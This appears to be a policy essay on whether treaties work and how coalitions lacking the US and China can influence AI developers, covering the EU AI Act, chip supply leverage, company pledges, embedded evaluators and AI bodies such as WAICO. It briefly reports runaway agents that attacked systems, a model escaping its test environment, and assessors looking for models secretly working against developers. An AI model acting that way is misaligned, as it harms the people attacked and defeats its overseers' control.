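A handful of treaties can't settle what treaties do in general. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tackled the wider question with methods from medical research. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine, and together they covered 53 treaties. (*Lessons for COP30* describes this as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist.)

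The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). They then combined the results by field and looked for treaty features associated with better outcomes.

Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, maritime issues and security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, was associated with less child labour.

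Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. He added that treaties negotiated by a few countries, perhaps fewer than five, seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories.

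Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. That conclusion would cast doubt on almost every AI agreement so far, but it goes further than the evidence supports. A Z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and how precisely it is measured, so a small effect across 150 countries can score higher than a large one across 20. An average for a whole field can also hide a treaty that worked very well, such as the Montreal Protocol.

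The finding on enforcement deserves more weight than a pattern found afterwards, because the study's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement as one of the comparisons to make. But governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the effect attributed to penalties would be due to the governments' intentions.

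Studies that compare a treaty's members with outsiders can also measure the gap between the two groups correctly and still miss most of the treaty's overall effect. If outsiders copy the members, as the United States partly did with landmines, the two groups look alike and the treaty seems to have achieved nothing. If polluting factories move to countries outside the treaty, the members look cleaner by comparison and the treaty seems to have achieved more than it did.

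### Who signs, and which treaties people remember

The team's results also depended on when a study began measuring. Effects were largest at signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once a treaty entered into force, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He thinks negotiating and signing change how governments behave. But a government may also sign a treaty because it has just changed its policy, in which case the measured effect would come from that earlier decision rather than the treaty.

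This is selection bias. Suppose 60 of 100 states join a landmine ban but would have given up their mines without it, while the other 40 keep their mines and stay out. The ban looks completely effective, because all the members and none of the outsiders are free of mines, even though it changed nothing.

Political scientists have argued about this over an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of these governments would have behaved well without it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agree that selection is a real problem but argue that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and constrain them. They attribute von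 Stein's different results more to her statistical assumptions than to selection.

The landmine ban fits their view. Many members had little use for mines and lost nothing by giving them up. Finland and Poland saw a use for them, yet both joined in 2012 and destroyed their stocks. Their later withdrawal weakens the ban, but it is also evidence that the ban had constrained them, because a state has no need to leave a treaty that doesn't restrict it.

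Aichele and Felbermayr dealt with selection by comparing one country's trade with different partners in the same year. For example, a greener public in Germany might lead the government to accept Kyoto and also change what people buy. If that affects German imports from China and France equally, the comparison cancels it out. It doesn't cancel out changes that affect only trade with China, so the method is good but doesn't fully rule out selection.

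*Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* uses ratification records to estimate how far states follow one another. In its model, American ratification of the 1992 climate convention made Russia more likely to ratify that convention, and Brazil more likely to ratify the landmine ban. The effect on Russia is plausible, but it is hard to see why a climate treaty would affect Brazil's decision on landmines. The model may therefore partly reflect which governments were joining treaties in those years.

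The well-known cases are not a fair sample of partial agreements. People write about the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and about Kyoto because it disappointed, but few write about a treaty that attracted six signatures and was then forgotten.

### Which conditions went with outsiders changing course

With so few cases any ranking is tentative, but some conditions accompanied a change of course much more often than others. From most to least important, they seem to be:

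1. Joining cost the outsider little. This was true of France and China in 1992, and of Russia and Australia under Kyoto. The drawback is that a state which gives up little by joining usually changes little afterwards. Russia's ratification brought Kyoto into force without requiring Russia to cut anything.
2. Members controlled something the outsider wanted. The Montreal Protocol used trade and money to move states that would otherwise have had reason to wait, and this is the best case of a treaty changing what outsiders did as well as what they signed. The EU's support for Russian membership of the World Trade Organization worked in a similar way, although it had nothing to do with the climate.
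3. The outsider got a new government. Australia joined Kyoto after an election, and American policy on landmines has followed the party in the White House since 2014. A treaty can't bring about an election result, but it can give a friendlier government something to join. The next government may of course leave again.
4. The members' example made the outsider's conduct look shameful. This may have helped to restrain the United States on landmines, but it did nothing to restrain Russia, and no nuclear power has disarmed because of it.

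A large membership seems to matter less than any of these. The Montreal Protocol took effect with about 30 members, fewer than half as many as the nuclear ban has now.

The United States already belonged to the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty when China joined them, so neither is a precedent for a coalition that lacks both countries. The Kyoto Protocol is a closer precedent because Russia and Australia joined it without the United States, but neither had to give up much. No great power gave up something it considered vital to its security under these treaties while its main rival remained free to keep it.

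## Reaching firms whose governments stay outside

Companies whose governments refuse to join a treaty may still want foreign customers, depend on foreign equipment and have made promises of their own. Members of an AI safety body can use these as leverage without waiting for the US or Chinese government to join. This leverage can get them safety tests and answers to some questions, but so far it has given them very little say over what a company trains.

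### What a company can do that its government can't

| | Home state | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a treaty | Can join and take on legal duties | Can't join, but can sign pledges and contracts |
| Models and information | Has what it demands, buys or tests | Holds the models and training records, and employs the people who understand them |
| Compelling others | Can pass laws, fine companies and block sales | Can commit only itself and its contractors |
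| Moving or withdrawing | Can leave a treaty, usually after giving notice | Can withdraw a product overnight, but can't easily move the whole company |
| Checking rivals | Has intelligence services and can negotiate inspections | Sees mainly what rivals release |

Normally, only states and international organizations such as the EU can be parties to a treaty. If Google promised the signatories of the Call for Control that it would accept inspections, the promise would be a contract or a public pledge. A treaty's duties would apply to Google only through some country's law.

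Companies know far more about their models than any government does, but Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

An American AI company can switch off a product in France in an afternoon, but moving to France to escape American law would be much harder. Most of its engineers, investors and data centres are in the United States, and the US government can forbid it to export its models. European officials therefore have to take a threat to leave their market seriously, while American officials can mostly ignore a threat to leave the country.

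Companies also cannot easily check one another. OpenAI has no right to inspect Anthropic's servers, and the two would risk a lawsuit under American competition law if they privately agreed to slow down. If a company is willing to hold back only when its rivals do, it needs a government or some other trusted outsider to tell it what they are doing.

A state without frontier developers lacks most of the powers that the developers' home states have. But it can still decide what foreign companies may sell on its territory, and the EU has gone furthest in using that power.

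### How the EU AI Act reaches American companies

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU to keep the required documents and deal with the authorities.

All these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Those with the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training.

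The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI (which Soares calls X) signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

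The AI Act binds Meta even though Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whereas a treaty doesn't bind a state that refuses to sign it. Meta has to show without the code that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission has more reason to ask it questions. xAI is in the same position on copyright and transparency, because it signed only the code's safety and security chapter, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

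Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

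Before it had these powers, the Commission relied largely on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model. At that point the British AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly.

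### Questions, but no fines yet

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

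On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their runaway agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The record on incident reports is mixed. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had told the Commission about their July incidents before they became public. But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still had no overall picture.

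By early December there was no sign that the Commission had fined an AI developer under these powers or ordered a model off the market. Four months is a short time for a regulator with a new law, and Virkkunen said that enforcement always begins with requests for information. Still, Chloé Touzet of the safety organization SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Three European organizations complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarized, that the most demanding duties depend on how companies describe themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. The Commission has to find out that something is wrong before it can fine a company, so the power to fine is of limited use without such checks.

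### Inspecting ships from countries outside the treaty

Port authorities have used similar leverage for more than 40 years. A ship is regulated mainly by the country whose flag it flies, and owners can choose a country with low fees and relaxed supervision. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982, maritime authorities from 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results.

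The main conventions on ship safety and pollution require members to give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than their own. Members don't need the flag state's consent to enforce the rules. They inspect ships more often if the flag has a poor record, hold ships with serious defects until the owner repairs them, and can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

AI regulators could easily copy the shared database. If Spain's authority had tested a model properly, Canada's could accept the result and spend its money on something else. Companies with a history of incidents could face more tests. But an AI inspector needs the developer to grant access, while a port inspector can walk into the engine room. The big shipping nations also helped write the standards that port inspectors enforce. And a ship has to enter a port to unload its cargo, whereas anyone can download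 an open-weight model even if its developer does no business in Europe.

### Where market access stops working

A government can use market access to get a developer to accept a test much more easily than a halt, because a company will leave a market if staying costs more than the market is worth. Suppose a developer makes €10 billion a year in profit, €2 billion of it from the EU. It would probably pay €50 million for an outside evaluation. But if the EU demanded a delay to every release worldwide, and the delay cost the company a third of its profit, it would lose over €3 billion by complying and only €2 billion by leaving. It might also stay and sell Europeans an older model.

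Companies will pay more to comply when more markets are at stake. If the EU, Canada, Australia and India together provided €4 billion of that profit, complying with the same delay would cost less than leaving all four markets.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because separate versions of their products are too expensive. The effect should be strong for testing requirements, since customers elsewhere often get the same model, and weaker for labels and filters, which a company can switch on country by country.

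Companies have already withheld products from Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the Act's effects, but they show that companies will accept some lost sales. A delay can even improve safety, since customers elsewhere will discover the faults first, but it doesn't protect European computers from an agent that attacks them from a laboratory in California.

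Whether the AI Act covers such a laboratory is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that it doesn't apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The aim is sensible, but this is a bold reading of the text, and the companies could well challenge it in court. Even if the Commission won, it would gain authority only after the model had escaped. The Code does somewhat better, because signatories agree to assess the risks of their most advanced models during development too, but this duty doesn't cover models they never intend to sell.

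Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw one and press websites and cloud companies to stop offering it, but it can't delete the copies that people have already saved. A Chinese company that gives its model away may also have no European revenue to lose. *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, from the Bulgarian outlet Таралеж, reported that Virkkunen said several Chinese companies had also received questions. If that is right, the Commission at least intends to apply the law to them, though they may not answer. A useful rule for open-weight models would have to require tests before the first release.

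The threat of American retaliation could also discourage the Commission from imposing large fines. Soares reported that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a separate law on competition in digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a maximum fine under the AI Act could exceed $10 billion. The Commission will consider the risk of tariffs before it imposes a fine that large. Uuk summarizes a Financial Times report that EU officials hope for a friendlier response now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. They may get one, but a president has wide powers to retaliate through trade without new legislation.

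The Commission could more easily defend a small, well-documented fine for hiding an incident than a huge one for having an unsafe model, because it would not first have to win an argument about what safety means.

### Withholding what chip makers need

Members could also put pressure on the supply of chips. Several steps in making advanced AI chips depend on companies outside the United States and China:

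| Step | Main suppliers | Roughly how soon a cut-off would slow American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML, the only maker), with German optics | A year or more for new machines, sooner if servicing also stopped |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and silicon wafers | Mainly Japan | Months, once stocks ran out |
| Manufacturing and packaging | Mainly Taiwan | Months |
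| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | Mainly South Korea | Months |

Brookings adds measuring equipment to the list of supplies from Europe, Japan and South Korea. A supply cut-off would limit how fast companies expand, but none of these countries could switch off the chips already running in American data centres. A cut-off could therefore matter a good deal over two years but hardly at all over two months.

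The threat is credible only if the country making it would rather carry it out than back down. Brookings expects even a modest project by middle powers to provoke a reaction. It says Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use tariffs on semiconductors, or link the dispute to security relationships. The last may be the most powerful, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American help against their neighbours. It is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the United States over a disagreement about safety tests.

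US law also lets Washington restrict where a Dutch or Japanese company sells some equipment made with American technology. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, largely because the United States objected.

That weakens a plan that Forethought discusses, in which middle powers threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead if the United States denies them frontier AI. They would even ask for "kill switches" that let allies disable American data centres if Washington broke its word. Forethought admits that the threat is far outside what politicians would now consider. The threat is also a poor way to improve safety, because redirecting the chips would speed up China's AI development while slowing America's.

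Recent disputes suggest that the ability to absorb retaliation matters as much as control over supply. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which helped bring the United States to a trade truce. That autumn the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European car makers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

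The supplier countries have also tied themselves to the United States. Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories meant to secure AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department tells signatories that they can't also belong to "duplicative" initiatives with conflicting expectations. Nobody seems to know whether the department sent it. The obvious target was a Chinese organization, but the wording could also cover a coalition that used chip supplies to demand safety rules.

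Withholding supplies is not a credible threat at present, and Brookings argues against even presenting it as a threat. It might become credible if several supplier governments thought a superpower was about to lose control of a superintelligence, because they would then fear retaliation less than the loss of control. Until then, suppliers would do better to ask buyers to report where advanced machines and chips end up. The United States wants much of that information too, to catch smuggling to China.

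### What companies have promised on their own

The most ambitious company pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit in February 2025, how it would decide that a risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

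About a dozen companies had published a policy by the deadline or soon after, though xAI's was only a draft. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing safety information at the same time. Google said it was meeting its commitments. OpenAI had meanwhile revised its policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The revision is honest about the incentive, but it weakens the promise when the race is most dangerous.

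The Seoul commitments did help lawmakers later. The EU's Code and California's SB-53 both require advanced developers to have a written safety framework, much like the ones the companies had promised. Lawmakers could demand this more easily because several companies had already written one.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Amodei said that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

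Anthropic has kept its promise fairly well. It gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to the researchers much as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

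METR had criticized Anthropic even with less access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of the company's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with questions that were too coarse.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, looks less independent. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

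OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is more restrictive. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

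Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports these terms and is largely sympathetic, but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher (its publisher is suing OpenAI), but both articles say the access doesn't match an employee's. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

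Still, these assessors will see unreleased models and training data, which members of the Call for Control cannot demand to see. A middle power could learn a lot by reading the assessors' reports or hiring people who have done such assessments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September extended part of this to more companies. Trump signed it with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

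Meta signed this text after refusing the EU's Code, so Washington can evidently bring in a company that Brussels couldn't, though it may also have asked for less. A company can choose a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor sees and still claim to have honoured the accord. Even with a tough auditor, test results often fail to predict what a model does in the real world, as researchers explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

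### When the home state gives an order

The US government doesn't have to rely on promises. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the directive didn't order a general shutdown.

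The order came after Amazon reported finding a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic obeyed, but said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws found this way were minor ones that other public models could also find. Two weeks later Washington let some trusted American organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. DW reported, citing a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

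No foreign regulator could have done this. The European Commission can restrict a model in Europe, after requesting information and following a legal procedure, but it couldn't have cut off users in Texas. Washington also influenced OpenAI, which had received no such order. The company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

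The power worked quickly, but it wasn't a good safety procedure. Anthropic says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, through a process with clear legal rules and technical evidence. The directive mainly distinguished between American and foreign users, which has no bearing on whether a model is safe. A German hospital using Fable to find weaknesses in its network, for example, would have lost the model without warning and had nobody to appeal to. The order also concerned access, and nothing in Anthropic's statement suggests that the company had to stop training new models.

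American courts can limit such orders. A judge rejected the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Courts can also put pressure on developers. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, and said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to demand internal documents that no international AI body could obtain.

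A treaty without the United States provides no power comparable to the June order, but other countries can't assume that the US government will use that power to protect them.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

Companies sometimes come to support a rule they once opposed, and DuPont is the usual example. The American chemical company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. For the next decade it argued that the evidence fell short, and around 1980 it cut back its search for substitutes.

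DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in September 1986, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. By then an environmental group's lawsuit had pushed the US government towards new domestic rules, and DuPont preferred limits that would also apply to its European competitors. Early in March 1988 it refused a request from three senators to honour its old promise and stop production. Later that month an international scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within ten days DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs.

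The promise alone achieved nothing for 13 years, although the senators did quote it. DuPont acted once it expected regulation at home, the evidence was hard to dispute, and it could hope to sell substitutes. AI developers that expected strict American rules would have the same reason to want those rules applied to foreign rivals, which would make them valuable allies for an international body. But a company that gives up building more powerful models has no obvious substitute to sell, so AI companies would probably support common testing long before they supported a halt.

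### Letting companies help write the rules

Governments took the opposite approach with tobacco. The World Health Organization's convention on tobacco control has 183 parties, but the United States signed and never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under its guidelines, officials should meet companies only when regulation requires it, hold those meetings openly, and not accept voluntary codes in place of law. Lawsuits in the United States had forced the release of millions of internal documents, which showed that companies had hidden what they knew about cancer and worked to weaken the WHO.

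The convention also shows that a country can regulate powerful foreign companies even when one of their main home countries stays out. Australia banned logos and brand colours from cigarette packets in 2012. An Asian subsidiary of Philip Morris challenged the ban in international arbitration and lost in 2015.

AI regulators can't fully copy this exclusion. A health ministry can measure what cigarettes do without the manufacturer's help, but outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Most AI products also have real benefits, which makes it harder to treat the whole industry as an opponent of public health.

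They could copy part of it by having developers hand over information and comment publicly on draft rules, but not choose their own examiners, pay them directly or vote on what counts as an acceptable risk. Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and the signatories meet regularly to set their own standards. The EU could do better on its own territory, because the AI Act already requires companies with the most capable models to use outside experts. It could charge those companies a fee, put the money in a common fund and let the AI Office assign the evaluators.

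## What AI bodies with missing members have delivered, and how legitimate they are

The EU can make such demands because a law authorizes them. Most of the international AI bodies and declarations that governments have agreed on since 2023 have no such legal backing, and none imposes binding duties on both the United States and China.

| Body or declaration | Who belongs | United States | China | What it can require |
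|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes, 2024 | 10 members | Member | Outside | Nothing |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | The EU, Britain and others | Signed, not ratified | Outside | Legal duties for states that ratify |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | About 60 signatories | Refused | Signed | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 40 experts; all UN members may attend the Dialogue | Voted against the panel's membership | Voted for it | Nothing |
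| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Nearly 90 signatories | Signed | Signed | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 38 signatories | Outside, though invited | Founder and host | Nothing so far |

### An outsider that chooses its forums

Romero and Patrick (2026) argue in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* that the Trump administration's record on international cooperation varies by subject and institution, and isn't a simple repudiation. In February 2025, for example, the United States refused to sign the statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A year later it signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

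The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi declaration, probably because of their wording. The Paris statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI and for more coordination of its governance, while the New Delhi declaration stressed voluntary cooperation. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion article, describes the American position as a yes to voluntary coordination. Neither a change of government nor a fear of legal duties can explain the difference, since the same administration made both choices and neither text was binding. Britain also refused to sign in Paris, partly because it thought the text said too little about national security, so governments can reject the same text for asking too much or too little.

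Neither declaration has had a documented effect on any developer's behavior. The summits achieved slightly more. The Paris summit was the deadline that got most of the companies in the Seoul commitments to publish their safety policies. In New Delhi, several developers promised to improve their tests in languages other than English. A public deadline seems to have influenced companies more than the text of the declarations did.

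### The institutes' network

The network of government AI institutes kept the United States as a member partly by changing its name. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US government had already dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

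Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China has never been a member. The Biden administration founded the network mainly with friendly countries, and China set up its own association of safety researchers a few months later.

The network compares test methods but can't inspect a model or order a change to one. In 2025, several members ran a joint exercise in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. They used models that anyone could download, so they didn't need a developer's permission.

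It is harder to show that the network has changed what the American government does. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the San Diego meeting reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing, but added that this consensus reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". The United States may therefore have influenced the other members more than they influenced it. The other members can still benefit, since a good American test method is useful in other countries too.

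There is no documented case of a developer changing a model because of the network's joint work, though some of its members have brought about such changes on their own.

### A binding treaty that hardly touches frontier AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the only binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain, the EU and seven other states signed it in September 2024, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Παγκόσμια συμφωνία για το AI* (2024). Canada, Japan and Switzerland have signed since. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after the first signings, fewer than five had done so.

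States that ratify the treaty must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban or suspend some uses. They needn't apply it to national security, and they can choose how to deal with private companies, a freedom American negotiators had pushed for. The other governments weakened the text partly to keep the United States involved, but the United States still hasn't ratified it.

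More ratifications would make little difference to a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The convention covers AI systems in general, and none of its provisions specifically address what the most capable models can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore left it out of its count. Eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the convention without taking on any duty aimed at general-purpose models.

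### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. But in February 2026 the vote to appoint the panel's 40 members split 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. China voted in favour.

Two American and two Chinese scientists nevertheless sit on the panel, because its members serve as individuals. The US government can refuse to support the panel's findings, but it can't easily keep American expertise out of them. The panel's clearest effect so far is modest. Its brief on loss of control gave the leaders who launched the Call for Control a scientific text to cite.

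Governments, companies and researchers attended the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Chatham House reported. The Dialogue covers safe development, the needs of developing countries, compatibility between national rules, and AI's social and economic effects, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It can't adopt rules, and no government or company is known to have changed course because of it.

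### What China's organization does with China inside it

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a different test case from the other bodies because China, which hosts frontier AI development, founded and leads it. China proposed it in July 2025 alongside a 13-point plan for AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Twenty-nine countries signed Waico's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones among the signatories. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the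 end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). None of the original 29 was a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

China ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), the first of 38 founding members to do so (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia accepted it later that month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian site Klerk, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the date may apply only to Russia.

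A Council takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The foreign policy magazine India's World lists WAICO's tasks as training and equipping poorer countries, technical standards, making systems work together, open-source software, and coordination with the UN, none of which involves inspecting Chinese developers.

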